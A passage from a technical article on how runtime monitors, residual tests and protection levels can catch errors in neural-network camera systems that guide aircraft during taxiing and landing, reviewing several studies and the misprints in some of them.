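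Darkness caused failures elsewhere on the same runway, where the network could no longer detect the centreline. A monitor therefore can't predict from brightness alone whether the network's output will be correct.

Valentin and colleagues try to detect ordinary images that the network misreads. Their network divides an image into 256 patches and describes each one with 384 numbers. An algorithm then breaks these descriptions into combinations of 512 recurring patterns. The researchers classify a pattern as content if it behaves the same way across images from two simulators and two satellite sources, as they expect patterns for features like runway edges to do. They classify the other patterns, such as those for haze or colour, as style.

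The monitor uses 34 of the patterns, mostly content patterns, to judge whether the network has found enough of the features it needs. On an artificial test set it reached an AUROC of 0.96, meaning that it scored a random image from outside the network's scope higher than a random one from inside it 96% of the time. Because the test set was artificial, the result doesn't show how many real misreadings the monitor would catch.

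### A classifier trained on failures

A wrong output may be harmless. If the network misjudges the cross-track error for a moment while the aircraft is near the centreline, the controller usually has time to bring the aircraft back on course. In *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023) therefore trained a monitor to predict whether the aircraft will leave the runway, rather than whether the network is wrong.

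To label the training images, they used reachability analysis, which computes the states from which the aircraft will leave the runway within a given time, here eight seconds. A state consists of the cross-track error, the distance along the runway and the heading. Let *l*(*x*) be the distance from state *x* to the runway edge, negative if the aircraft is already off the runway. The value of a state is the smallest distance that the aircraft reaches in the next eight seconds:

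V(x) = min l(x(τ)), for 0 ≤ τ ≤ 8 s

If *V* is zero or less, the state is unsafe. The software works backwards in small time steps, so it doesn't need to simulate eight seconds of taxiing from every state. It gives each state the smaller of its present distance to the edge and the value of the state that follows it. For example, a state 2 m from the edge gets a value of −0.5 m if the network's steering leads to a state with that value. To find out how the network steers, the researchers rendered an image in the X-Plane simulator at each of about a million states and ran TaxiNet on it.

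They repeated this for three runways at 9 a.m. and 9 p.m., under clear and overcast skies, and labelled 240,000 images as safe or unsafe. They then trained a neural network to predict the label from the image alone. In tests at 5 p.m. on the same runways and two new ones, at San Francisco and Newark, the network recognised between 90% and 97% of the unsafe images.

Two common alternatives did worse. Labelling images by the size of TaxiNet's error marked some harmless states as failures and missed some states where a small error led the aircraft off the runway. Treating disagreement among five trained versions of TaxiNet as a warning missed some unsafe states because all five agreed on a wrong answer, and it raised false alarms in some safe states where they disagreed.

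The fallback reduces the aircraft's speed by 0.01 m/s for each flagged image. In one test case, this cut the share of starting states from which the aircraft ended up off the runway from 25.75% to 18.24%. Slow braking probably explains some of the remaining failures. The system processes 25 images a second, so even if the monitor flags every image, an aircraft travelling at 5 m/s needs 20 seconds and 50 m to stop.

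Gupta and colleagues don't report how often the monitor slowed the aircraft or how many of those interventions were necessary. They found that many of its errors involved states close to the boundary between safe and unsafe, where two nearly identical images can have different outcomes. The monitor also did poorly on a runway with yellow lines, which did not appear in its training images.

The 2024 version uses 40,000 further images to set the alarm threshold so that the monitor should catch 99.5% of unsafe images. It flags an image when the estimated probability of failure reaches 1.9%, instead of the usual 50%. In clear evening conditions at San Francisco, it caught 99.9% of the unsafe images, but its overall accuracy fell from 84.8% to 72.3%. Almost all its mistakes must have been false alarms, so it flagged more than a quarter of the safe images.

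At Newark it caught 98.1%, short of the target. The 99.5% holds only if the new images come from the same mix of conditions as the 40,000 images, none of which were from Newark or taken in the evening. When Chakraborty and colleagues added images from the test conditions, the average rose to 99.5%, but accuracy at San Francisco fell further, to 67%.

### A fallback planned before it is needed

A warning helps only if the aircraft can still reach safety after the warning. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) combines a monitor with a controller that always keeps a safe stop available.

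The taxiing network learned from 40,000 simulator images, all taken on clear mornings. The test runs started in clear weather, but conditions such as rain or snow could reduce visibility along the way. In one set of 20 runs without the monitor, rain began after 20 seconds and the aircraft left the runway every time.

The monitor uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into fewer numbers and then reconstructs it. This one was also trained only on images taken on clear mornings, so it reconstructs such images well and others badly. The difference between the original and the reconstruction is the anomaly score.

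The researchers define a fault as an error in the taxiing network's estimate of more than 1.3 m in position or 7° in heading. To set the threshold, they ran 100 simulations and recorded the anomaly score when the first fault occurred. With *N* faulty runs, the method guarantees that the monitor misses at most this share of faults:

δ + 1/(N + 1)

The designer chooses δ, and a smaller δ causes more alarms. A guarantee of 5% requires at least 20 faulty runs, and a guarantee of one in 100,000 requires about 100,000 such runs. The guarantee also assumes that the aircraft will meet the same mix of weather as those runs did.

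At every step, the controller plans both the next normal movement and a stop that relies only on the measured speed. It allows the movement only if the stop would keep the aircraft within 6 m of the centreline, even with the largest error that does not count as a fault. Suppose the aircraft is taxiing at 5 m/s, can brake at 2 m/s² and appears to be parallel to the centreline. It needs 6.25 m to stop, and if the heading estimate is off by 7°, it moves 0.76 m sideways in that distance. The position estimate may also be off by 1.3 m. The controller must therefore keep the estimated cross-track error below 6 − 1.3 − 0.76 ≈ 3.9 m.

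Sinha and colleagues tested the monitor on 900 new runs. With a permitted miss rate of 10%, the aircraft never went beyond the 6 m limit. More than 80% of the runs in which the monitor stopped the aircraft would otherwise have ended in failure. The main results don't include the share of the 900 runs that the monitor stopped. The monitor rarely raised an alarm in runs without a fault, even with a permitted miss rate of 5%.

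Some stops are unnecessary because a fault doesn't always take the aircraft off the runway. An error of 1.5 m counts as a fault, but it is harmless when the aircraft is near the centreline. The system can't return to normal taxiing after a stop, so each unnecessary stop ends the run.

### The case for and against these monitors

These monitors need no extra hardware and keep working when satellite signals are jammed. The extra computation can be modest. For example, the classifier of Gupta and colleagues reduced the processing rate from 33 images a second to 25.

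These monitors can also warn earlier. In the first section's example, a check comparing the camera with GPS, set to a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, raised an alarm only once the two differed by 4.3 m. An anomaly score can cross its threshold as soon as heavy rain appears in the image, before the aircraft has moved off course.

The main weakness of these monitors is that they rely on the same camera as the network. If the camera twists on its mount, the image can stay sharp and show a runway with all the usual features. The network's activations may also look normal, even though its position estimate is wrong. A GPS position could reveal the error because it does not come from the image.

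The thresholds also depend on limited data. The runway comparison and the taxiing studies all used simulated or synthetic images, and the results at San Francisco and Newark show how much a monitor's performance can change at a new airport.

Checking many images doesn't necessarily make up for a high miss rate. The three runway monitors together missed 52% of the wrong images. If detections were independent from image to image, the monitors would miss ten wrong images in a row about 0.1% of the time. But successive images of the same runway are very similar, so a monitor that accepts the first wrong image may well accept the next nine.

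### Using an anomaly score alongside other sensors

The simplest way to use an anomaly score is as a switch, which has to treat the camera as either good or bad. Chakraborty and colleagues, for example, simulated a fallback that estimates the aircraft's position from GPS.

The monitor can instead increase the camera's assumed error as the score rises. A designer could group test images by score and measure the standard deviation of the position errors in each group. If it were 0.5 m for low scores and 2.0 m for high ones, the monitor would use those values in the weighted average. In the first section's example, where the camera was wrong by 3 m, raising the assumed error from 0.5 m to 2.0 m reduces the error of the average from 2.6 m to 0.8 m.

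The method does harm when the score is wrong. Take an aircraft on the centreline with a correct camera reading of 0 m and a faulty GPS reading of 3 m, with a standard deviation of 1.2 m for GPS. Harmless fog then raises the anomaly score:

| Camera's assumed standard deviation | Weighted average | Difference between the sources |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m (low score) | 0.4 m | 2.3 standard deviations |
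| 2.0 m (high score) | 2.2 m | 1.3 standard deviations |

The false warning gives most of the weight to the faulty GPS reading. It also makes the disagreement look normal, so the monitor is less likely to notice the GPS fault. A score that is too low has the same effect as an overconfident network.

The designer can limit both problems. The monitor could use the larger standard deviation for the average but keep the original one for the comparison. The 3 m difference would then still exceed a threshold of 1.96 standard deviations, and the aircraft could slow down while the sources disagree. Keeping the original value causes more alarms when the camera is degraded. A low score should also never reduce the camera's assumed error below its normal value, because the network can still misread an ordinary-looking image.

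The score could also be an input to a probability calculation like the one for the obstruction rule, though a single alarm may add little information. In the runway comparison, the network has a 20% chance of being wrong on ordinary test images before any alarm. An OMS alarm raises this to 38%, and an OOD alarm raises it only to 21%. An OOD alarm would be more informative on a flight where heavy noise or blur was common, because the network is wrong much more often on such images.

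## Testing detected runway corners against the surveyed runway

A landing system's monitor can check the runway corners detected by a network against the runway's known shape. If the network has found all four corners correctly, there is a camera pose from which the surveyed corners would appear at those pixels, apart from noise, but there is usually no such pose if it has badly misplaced one. Valentin and colleagues based a test for their landing system on this idea, adapting it from RAIM, the method satellite receivers use to find faulty signals. According to Inside GNSS's *Vision-Integrated Systems for Safety-Critical Aviation Applications*, many other monitoring methods for cameras also derive from RAIM.

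### How RAIM checks satellites

A satellite receiver works out its distance to each satellite from the travel time of the signal. The receiver's clock is slightly off, and an error of one microsecond changes every distance by 300 m. The receiver therefore solves for four unknowns: three position coordinates and its clock error.

With four satellites, a receiver can always find a position and clock offset that fit the measurements perfectly, even if one satellite is faulty. A fifth satellite adds a measurement that can be predicted from the other four. If that satellite's clock jumps by 100 nanoseconds, its measured distance is off by 30 m, and the five measurements no longer agree. Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) finds the position that fits best and raises an alarm if the mismatch is too large for noise to explain. With six satellites, the receiver can leave out each one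 in turn and see which omission restores the agreement.

### From satellites to runway corners

In the landing system, corners take the place of satellites and pixel coordinates take the place of distances. The test has four steps:

1. The network predicts each corner's horizontal and vertical position in the image, *u* and *v*, and a standard deviation for each.
2. A solver finds the pose that best fits the surveyed corners. It starts from a guess, calculates where the corners would appear, and adjusts the six numbers of the pose to reduce the weighted differences.
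3. The software projects the surveyed corners back into the image from the fitted pose, which gives the positions û and v̂.
4. It adds up the squared residuals, each divided by its predicted variance, and rejects the whole set of corners if the sum is too large:

S = Σ [(u − û)²/σᵤ² + (v − v̂)²/σᵥ²]

The documentation of RunwayLib.jl, software by the paper's first author, includes an example of the second step. The aircraft is 2,000 m before the runway, 12 m to one side and 150 m up, and the corner positions have random errors of 2 pixels. In the one random draw shown, the solver's position estimate is off by 2.8 m along the runway, 1.7 m sideways and 1.1 m in height.

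If the corner errors follow the predicted bell curves, S follows a chi-square distribution, which describes a sum of squared standard normal variables. Its shape depends on the degrees of freedom, here the number of measurements minus the number of unknowns. Four corners give eight measurements and a pose has six unknowns, so two degrees of freedom remain. In that case, the probability that noise alone pushes S above a threshold *x* is

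P(S > x) = exp(−x/2)

A false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 requires a threshold of x = 2 ln(100,000) ≈ 23. At 30 images a second, that rate would give about one false alarm an hour if the images were independent. A 5% rate would require a threshold of about 6.

The solver absorbs much of any error by changing the pose. The residual retains only two of the eight dimensions, so it contains a quarter of the squared error in a single coordinate, on average across the eight coordinates. An error of 10 standard deviations in one coordinate therefore typically leaves a residual of about 5, barely above the threshold of √23 ≈ 4.8.

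For an aircraft lined up with the runway, the two remaining dimensions correspond to errors in the relative width and tilt of the runway's near and far edges. The near edge's width in the image gives the distance, which predicts the far edge's width. The near edge's tilt gives the aircraft's roll, which predicts the far edge's tilt. The solver uses the other four measurements, the horizontal and vertical positions of the two edges, to find the sideways position, height, heading and pitch, so an error in those measurements leaves almost no residual.

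### How the network learns its uncertainty

The network takes a 224-by-224-pixel crop that contains the runway. Standard image-processing layers reduce the crop to a coarse grid, and for each corner the network assigns a weight to every cell. The predicted position is the weighted average of the cell positions. For example, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 on two neighbouring cells put the corner a quarter of the way from the first to the second. A coarse grid can therefore give positions to a fraction of a pixel.

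A separate layer outputs the standard deviations. The training images come with true corner positions but not with true standard deviations, so the network has to learn these from its own errors. It does so by minimising the negative log-likelihood, a measure of how improbable the true positions are under the predicted distributions. Leaving out a constant, the loss for one coordinate with error *e* is

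loss = e²/(2σ²) + ln σ

The first term penalises large errors, especially when σ is small. The second term penalises a large σ. Over many similar images, the average loss is lowest when σ equals the root-mean-square error. If that error is 2 pixels, the average losses are:

| Predicted σ | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 2.00 |
| 2 pixels | 1.19 |
| 4 pixels | 1.51 |

Halving the correct value costs more than doubling it, so the loss discourages overconfidence more strongly.

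The formula printed in the paper counts the second term twice. Used as printed, it would make the network's standard deviations 29% too small. The paper's calibration results show a smaller shortfall, so this is probably a misprint.

### Results on the LARD images

Valentin and colleagues used 10,093 images from LARD for training and 1,261 for validation. They compared their weighted-average method with a standard output layer on three pretrained networks:

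| Network | Mean error, standard layer | Mean error, weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1.46 pixels | 0.80 pixels |
| ResNet50 | 2.50 pixels | 0.65 pixels |
| EfficientNet B5 | 10.59 pixels | 0.50 pixels |

All the models processed 30 to 60 images a second on a consumer laptop. The remaining tests used ResNet18. Its typical predicted standard deviation was about 1 pixel, in line with its actual errors, and the values of S on the validation images closely followed the chi-square distribution.

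These errors are measured in pixels of the cropped image. When the runway is too large for the crop, the software repeatedly halves the image's resolution until the runway fits. After two halvings, an error of 0.8 pixels corresponds to 3.2 pixels in the original image. The researchers chose crops that were certain to contain the runway. An aircraft would need another detector to find the runway first, and the experiment doesn't cover that detector's mistakes.

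The paper also describes a random 80/20 split between training and validation images, which doesn't match the image counts. If images were assigned individually at random, the network may have trained on runways that also appear in the validation set. The results would then be weak evidence of how the network performs at new airports. Valentin and colleagues call for further studies on real-world images.

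To test fault detection, the researchers reproduced an error they had seen in practice, in which the network placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. They kept the network's predictions and moved the surveyed far corners 184 m farther away, which creates the same kind of mismatch. The values of S for these cases were clearly separated from the normal ones. Because the survey was changed, the experiment also suggests that the test can reveal a wrong runway length in the database, but the alarm wouldn't show whether the network or the database was wrong.

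The paper gives no detection rate for this fault, and the rate must depend on the distance to the runway and the runway's length. Bruvik and colleagues simulate a camera 1 km before a runway that is 3 km long and 50 m wide, with corner errors of 1 pixel. In that image, the far edge is about 92 pixels wide. If the edge is placed 184 m too close, it becomes 96 pixels wide, a difference of about 3.1 standard deviations. A test with a threshold of 23 would catch this only about 6% of the time. The solver would account for the rest of the error by estimating the aircraft's height 2.4 m too low and changing its pitch estimate by 0.14°.

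With the same camera 500 m from a runway 1,500 m long, the same mistake would change the far edge's width by about 19 pixels, or 13 standard deviations, so the test would almost certainly catch it. The clear separation on LARD is therefore good evidence for the method, but it doesn't establish a detection rate for long runways or distant aircraft.

The validation set is also too small to confirm a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. Even if none of the 1,261 images had set off an alarm, the true rate could be as high as about 0.24% at 95% confidence.

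### What wrong uncertainties do to the test

Valentin and colleagues found their network slightly overconfident and suggest increasing each predicted standard deviation by about 20% for safety-critical use. This small correction matters because the threshold is far out in the tail of the distribution. If the real errors are 1.2 times as large as predicted, S is 1.44 times as large as it should be, and the false-alarm rate rises to exp(−23/2.88), or about 1 in 3,000 images. At 30 images a second, the average time between false alarms falls from about an hour to 100 seconds.

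The next table extends this calculation to other errors in the uncertainty. The last column is for a fault that leaves a residual of six true standard deviations.

| Predicted standard deviation | False alarms | Fault missed |
|---|---|---|
| Half the true value | 1 in 18 | 0.01% |
| True value divided by 1.2 | 1 in 3,000 | 2% |
| Correct | 1 in 100,000 | 10% |
| 1.2 times the true value | 1 in 16 million | 37% |
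| Twice the true value | Practically none | Nearly 100% |

As in the first section's comparison of two readings, understated uncertainty causes false alarms and overstated uncertainty makes the test miss faults. The paper describes both effects correctly but then concludes that "slight underconfidence is generally preferable to overconfidence", on the grounds that it keeps the test sensitive, though with more false alarms. An underconfident network overstates its uncertainty, which makes the test less sensitive and reduces false alarms. The paper's reason would therefore support slight overconfidence instead.

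A better argument for underconfidence is that it does little harm when the aircraft combines the camera's position estimate with data from other sensors. As with the anomaly score, a designer could use larger standard deviations when combining the data than in the test.

The rejection rule in the paper's printed algorithm is also reversed. The algorithm calculates the chi-square density at S and rejects the corners if the density is above a threshold. With two degrees of freedom, the density is highest when S is zero and falls as S grows, so the rule would reject the best predictions and accept the worst.

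The correct rule calculates the *p*-value, which is the probability of a value at least as large as S, and rejects the corners if it is too low. The paper's text describes such a test. RunwayLib.jl's *Integrity Check* also treats a *p*-value below a limit such as 5% as a failure, and Bruvik and colleagues reject the corners when the residual exceeds the threshold. The error is therefore in the printed algorithm, not the method, but an engineer who copied the algorithm would build a monitor that accepts corners it should reject and rejects corners it should accept.

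### Calibrating a network after training

A network usually makes smaller errors on its training images than on new ones, so the uncertainties it learns from them tend to be too small. In July 2026, Klushyn and colleagues published a way to correct this by freezing a trained network and adding layers that predict the uncertainty. The corner predictions stay the same, so a developer who has already tested them doesn't have to repeat that work.

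The researchers train the new layers on the frozen network's errors, again using the negative log-likelihood. For each corner, the layers predict an ellipse, which can represent errors that are larger in one direction or correlated between the horizontal and vertical coordinates. The researchers then use separate calibration images to calculate one scaling factor for each type of corner. If the errors on these images are typically 1.2 times as large as predicted, the factor is 1.2.

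A scaling factor corrects the width of the predicted distribution but not its shape. When the network located joints such as knees and ankles in photographs of people, large errors were more common than a bell curve predicts. Klushyn and colleagues fitted those errors better with the Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails. Heavier tails could greatly increase false alarms in a corner test. For example, if the two-dimensional residual followed a Student-t distribution with ten degrees of freedom and the correct variance, S would exceed 23 about once in 900 images instead of once in 100,000.

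For runway corners, the bell curve fitted much better. The Airbus dataset contains more than a million real images from approaches to several airports, by day and night, starting about 6 km from the runway. Klushyn and colleagues set aside 5% of them for calibration and 10% for testing. These images provide far stronger evidence than the LARD validation set, although successive images from one approach are similar and so aren't independent tests.

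The predicted uncertainty was less well calibrated for the aircraft's position than for the corners. The software converts corner uncertainty into position uncertainty by assuming that a small change in the image produces a proportional change in position. This approximation becomes poor at long range, where the runway covers few pixels. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Parameter Estimators and Calibration Metrics for Pose Estimation from Image Features*, compared it with two slower methods and found that it underestimates the uncertainty in some scenarios. The Airbus calculation also treats the camera's mounting angle and optical properties as exact, so the predicted uncertainty doesn't include errors in them.

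The network had a more serious problem in fog, which was unlike its training data. On a foggy approach to Charlotte, it failed on several images, and its predicted uncertainties did not consistently reflect these failures. Calibration on familiar images can't correct such errors, but the corner test may still catch them if the wrong corners don't fit the runway's shape.

### How many corners the test needs

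Klushyn and colleagues also discard corners with high predicted uncertainty before calculating the position. This protects the solver from poor measurements but removes redundancy that the corner test needs. With only three corners, the solver can fit all six measurements exactly, which leaves no residual error to test.

An inertial reference system can restore some redundancy by supplying the aircraft's orientation. The solver then has to find only three position coordinates.

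| Corners | Measurements | Left to test, full pose | Left to test, orientation known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | No solution | 1 |

The same numbers determine whether the monitor can identify a bad corner. When it solves for the full pose, it can't find the bad corner by leaving out each one in turn, as RAIM does with satellites, because any three corners fit perfectly. It therefore has to reject all four. When the orientation is known, any three corners still leave three degrees of freedom, so the monitor can check whether they agree.

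Bruvik and colleagues show that the test can reliably detect a type of fault only if the unaffected corners are enough to determine the pose. With four corners and an unknown orientation, this limits reliable detection to faults in a single corner. The 184 m error moved two corners together, so the test can detect some faults of this kind but can't be relied on to detect all of them. More keypoints, such as threshold markings, would help.

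### Errors that fit another pose

If all the corners are wrong in a way that fits some other pose, the solver finds that pose, the residuals stay small, and the test passes however large the error is. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that their test becomes weaker as the corner errors become more correlated. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the test can't detect the fault at all.

Correlated errors are more likely with corners than with satellites, because each satellite has its own clock and transmitter, whereas all the corners come from one image and one network. Bruvik and colleagues assume that corners fail independently, and they note that no calibrated fault statistics exist for such networks. If each corner failed independently once in 10,000 images, all four would fail together once in 10¹⁶ images. Mistakes about which runway is in view could make all four wrong much more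 often than that.

Suppose an airport has two parallel runways of the same size, 200 m apart, and the network marks the corners of the wrong one. The four corners have the right shape, so the solver puts the aircraft 200 m to one side of its true position with almost no residual. Inertial orientation doesn't help, because the solver still gets the camera's orientation right. Even a GPS position that was off by several metres would easily reveal the error. So would the left-right beam of an instrument landing system, if the correct runway has one.

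Detecting a twisted camera mount requires a different sensor, the inertial system, to supply the heading. With the camera simulated by Bruvik and colleagues, a sideways twist of 0.1° moves every corner by about 13 pixels. If the solver also estimates the orientation, it fits this shift as a change in the aircraft's heading, so the position stays nearly correct and the test passes. If the inertial system supplies the heading, the solver can fit the shift only by moving the estimated position sideways. But this moves the near corners in the image four times as far as the far ones, so it can't match a uniform shift. The best fit puts the aircraft about 2 m to the side and leaves S at about 170, far above the threshold of 31 for five degrees of freedom.

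An error of 0.1° in the inertial heading would produce the same alarm. The solver therefore has to include the uncertainty in the inertial system's orientation, which makes the test less sensitive to small twists.

The aircraft can detect an error in height with a radio altimeter, which measures the distance to the ground from the echo of a radio signal. If the corners fit a pose 10 m too high, the altimeter reading would be 10 m lower than the height from that pose, as long as the software accounts for the terrain before the runway. The Airbus system combines its camera-based position estimate with satellite navigation, the instrument landing system, the inertial system and a radio altimeter, so it has all the measurements needed for these comparisons.

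Surveyed data can also cause a consistent error. If the database places the whole runway 10 m too far east, its shape is unchanged and the corner test passes. The solver still finds the correct position relative to the real runway, but in map coordinates the aircraft appears 10 m too far east. A comparison with GPS would show the difference, even though the camera and GPS are both working. Switching to GPS would be the wrong response, because an aircraft that used GPS to follow the surveyed centreline would fly 10 m east of the real one.

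Comparisons with outside sensors work best for large errors. In the first section's example, a test comparing the camera with GPS at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% missed a 3 m fault 84% of the time. A sideways error of that size would usually pass both the GPS test and the corner test if the detected corners also fit another pose. To decide whether the camera is safe to use, a designer therefore needs a protection level, which is a bound on the position error that holds even when a fault is undetected.

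## Bounding the position error the corner test can miss

Every operation has an alert limit, the largest error it can tolerate. If the protection level exceeds this limit, the aircraft must treat the system as unavailable and use other instruments, even if the position is correct. With an alert limit of 40 m, for example, the aircraft can use the camera if the protection level is 25 m but not if it is 60 m.

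Satellite receivers already compute protection levels. In August 2026, Bruvik and colleagues published a method for computing protection levels for a pose estimated from runway corners in a camera image.

### How a large error passes the test

Suppose their simulated camera is on a 3° descent path, 2 km before a runway that is 50 m wide and 3 km long. In the image, the near edge of the runway is 184 pixels wide and the far edge is 74 pixels wide. If the network places one near corner 34 pixels too far inward, the near edge appears 150 pixels wide. Because a narrower edge looks more distant, the solver moves the estimated position back by about 430 m. From there, the far edge should be 68 pixels wide, 6 fewer than in the network's output.

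That small mismatch is nearly all the test can still detect. With corner errors of 1 pixel, the residual is 4.2 standard deviations, below the threshold of 4.8, and the test passes about two times in three. The estimated position is also 34 m too high and 10 m to one side.

The general rule follows from the equation that the solver works with. After dividing each measurement by its standard deviation, Bruvik and colleagues write

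z = Hβ + v + f

Here z is the difference between the measured corner coordinates and those predicted from the current estimate, and β is the correction to the pose. The matrix H gives the change in each coordinate for a small change in each part of the pose. The noise is v, and the fault is f. The least-squares solution multiplies z by H⁺, the pseudoinverse of H. This fits one part of the fault, HH⁺f, as a change in pose and leaves the rest, (I − HH⁺)f, in the residual.

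A fault that lies entirely in the absorbed part leaves no residual, whatever its size, so no finite bound can cover every possible fault. The designer has to state which faults the bound covers.

### Deriving the bound

Each fault hypothesis specifies a set of corners that may be wrong by any amount and in any direction. With four corners and an unknown orientation, the bound, like the corner test, covers only one wrong corner at a time. According to *Visual Measurement Integrity Monitoring for UAV Localization* (2019), two of the main early RAIM methods in satellite navigation also assumed at most one faulty measurement, and later work extended them to several.

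The designer next divides the permitted risk. The integrity risk is the probability that the error exceeds the bound while the test passes, and Bruvik and colleagues allow a total of 10⁻⁵. They give half to ordinary noise and half to faults, since no fault statistics exist that would justify another split. They also assume that each corner is faulty with probability 10⁻⁴, so one of the four is faulty with probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴. The test may therefore miss this share of the faults:

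5 × 10⁻⁶ / (4 × 10⁻⁴) = 0.0125

A miss rate of one in 80 is acceptable only because the assumed faults are rare.

The bound must hold for the worst fault, which is the one that moves the pose most for the least residual. The ratio of the two is the slope:

g = |error in the pose| / |residual| = |eᵀH⁺f| / ‖(I − HH⁺)f‖

The vector e selects one part of the pose, such as the height. A slope of 50 m means a fault can move the position by 50 m for each standard deviation of residual it leaves. *Solution separation versus residual-based RAIM* (Joerger, Chan and Pervan, 2014) gives a formula for the largest slope under each hypothesis, so the software doesn't have to search through directions.

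The bound on position error is the slope multiplied by λ, the size of the largest fault likely to pass the test. This is the residual at which the test misses exactly the permitted 1.25% of faults. The false-alarm rate of 10⁻⁵ sets the threshold at 4.8. If a fault leaves a residual of 7, noise must reduce it by 2.2 standard deviations for the test to pass, and the probability of that is about 1.4%. Noise in the residual's second dimension can only lengthen it, which lowers the probability to 1.1%. This is slightly below the permitted share, so λ is just under 7.

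Ordinary noise adds to the fault's effect, so the last step is a margin for it. A normally distributed error exceeds 4.57 standard deviations, in one direction or the other, with probability 5 × 10⁻⁶, the half of the budget set aside for noise. The protection level for each part of the pose is

PL = g_max λ + kσ

where g_max is the largest slope over all the hypotheses, λ ≈ 7.0, k ≈ 4.6, and σ is the standard deviation that noise alone causes in that part of the pose. The test catches almost all faults with a residual above λ. A fault with a smaller residual moves the pose by at most g_max λ, and noise rarely adds more than kσ.

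Both terms are proportional to the noise in the corner positions, so the bound would double if the corner errors had a standard deviation of 2 pixels instead of 1.

### The bound for four corners

At 2 km, the noise in the along-track position (the position along the runway's direction) has a standard deviation of about 15 m. The slopes differ enormously between corners. A fault in a far corner moves the position by about 2.4 m per standard deviation of residual, and a fault in a near corner by 95 m. The solver gets the distance almost entirely from the width of the near edge, and only the far edge, whose width changes slowly with distance, can contradict it. The along-track bound is then

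95 × 7.0 + 4.6 × 15 ≈ 730 m

This agrees with the simulation by Bruvik and colleagues, in which the bound exceeds 700 m at 2 km. They report bounds of 24 to 52 m for cross-track position and height. The pitch bound stays below 0.5°, but the roll and yaw bounds remain above 4°.

Alert limits for landing are much tighter. Zhu, Meurer and Günther (2022) put them on the order of ten metres in *Integrity of Visual Navigation*. LPV-200, a satellite-guided approach down to 200 feet (61 m) above the runway, has a vertical limit of 35 m and, according to the magazine *Coordinates*, a horizontal limit of 40 m. A camera that has to estimate its full pose from four corners would be unavailable under either standard.

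Separate bounds for each direction overstate the camera's error, however, because its errors are linked. In the example with the misplaced near corner, the aircraft appeared 34 m too high and 430 m too far back. A 3° path rises 23 m over those 430 m, so the aircraft would appear only 11 m above the path. The same formula can bound this deviation directly if e combines height with distance. At 2 km, the bound is about 18 m, which is still too large for a ten-metre limit but is a third of the bound on height alone.

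### Adding keypoints

More keypoints give the solver other ways to check the near corners. In a simulation with the camera 1 km before the runway and 150 m up, Bruvik and colleagues added keypoints along the runway's sides. The along-track bound fell from over 400 m with four keypoints to about 32 m with 20 and below 26 m with 30.

With many keypoints, the slope falls as 1/n, where n is the number of keypoints. The test becomes slightly less sensitive, and λ grows as n^¼, so the fault term falls as n^(−¾). The noise term falls more slowly, as n^(−½), and eventually dominates. Most of the improvement comes from no longer relying on only four corners, which leave the near edge almost unchecked. If the bound had fallen as n^(−½) from the start, 30 keypoints would still leave it at about 150 m.

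Adding keypoints also creates more pairs that can fail together. Thirty keypoints form 435 pairs. If each pair fails with probability 10⁻⁸, these double faults use up 44% of the permitted risk, and with 46 keypoints they use up all of it. The monitor must then also cover double faults, which requires at least five keypoints. Bruvik and colleagues calculated the bound for this case and found that it is higher, but that the increase shrinks as the number of keypoints grows.

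Finding that many keypoints is difficult in practice. *Keyline Detection with YOLO* (2026) points out that corners can leave the picture or become hidden during the final approach, so a solver that uses only keypoints loses its redundancy or fails. The paper's network detects whole lines, intended for a solver that accepts both lines and points, but the experiments don't measure the effect on position accuracy.

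Points along one line are also unlikely to fail independently. If the network mistakes the edge of a paved shoulder for the edge of the runway, every keypoint on that side is wrong. With 15 keypoints on a side, this mistake would have a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰ if the keypoints failed independently. The bound of 26 m is therefore realistic only if the network locates each keypoint from different evidence in the image.

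### Taking orientation from the inertial system

Using inertial orientation gives the corner test more redundancy and also tightens the bound. When the runway is straight ahead, moving along the approach and changing pitch shift the corners in nearly the same way, so a solver that estimates both cannot always separate them. With the orientation fixed, all three position bounds at 2 km fall sharply: the along-track bound from over 700 m to below 140 m, the cross-track bound to about 2.5 m and the height bound to about 6 m.

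The height and cross-track bounds would then meet the LPV-200 limits, and even a 10 m limit. The along-track bound would still exceed the 40 m horizontal limit.

These figures assume that the supplied orientation is exact. At 2 km, a heading error of 0.1° corresponds to a sideways error of 2,000 × tan 0.1° ≈ 3.5 m, which exceeds the 2.5 m bound. The solver's error would be slightly larger, about 4.2 m, because it also fits the far corners.

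As with the camera at 1 km, the corner test would usually catch an error of 0.1°, but the aircraft would then lose the use of the camera even though the network had made no mistake. Smaller errors are more likely to mislead the aircraft. A heading error of 0.05° moves the estimated position 2.1 m sideways and passes the test about half the time. A pitch error of 0.05° moves it about 4 m vertically and 38 m along the runway, and passes about nine times in ten. Because these errors persist from one image to the next, averaging over time doesn't remove them.

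A twisted camera mount has the same effect as an inertial error. Bruvik and colleagues don't state how accurate the supplied orientation would be.

A safer method is to treat the three inertial angles as measurements with their own standard deviations. The solver then estimates the full pose from eight corner coordinates and three angles. Repeating the calculation for the 2 km case in this way gives the following bounds:

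| Standard deviation of the supplied angles | Along-track | Cross-track | Height |
|---|---|---|---|
| No angles supplied | 730 m | 23 m | 54 m |
| 0.1° | 670 m | 15 m | 50 m |
| 0.01° | 190 m | 5 m | 12 m |
| Exact | 140 m | 2.5 m | 6 m |

The top and bottom rows closely match the published simulation. With a standard deviation of 0.1°, most of the gain disappears. The solver can fit a position 170 m wrong along the runway by changing the pitch by only 0.1°, so a pitch measurement of that accuracy hardly restricts the along-track position. Getting most of the published improvement would require the inertial system and the camera mount together to be accurate to about a hundredth of a degree.

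The table also assumes that the inertial system has no fault. A designer could add that fault as a hypothesis, because four corners are enough to determine the pose without the inertial angles. Since the protection level is the maximum over all hypotheses, adding one could raise the bounds but not lower them.

### The missing fault rate

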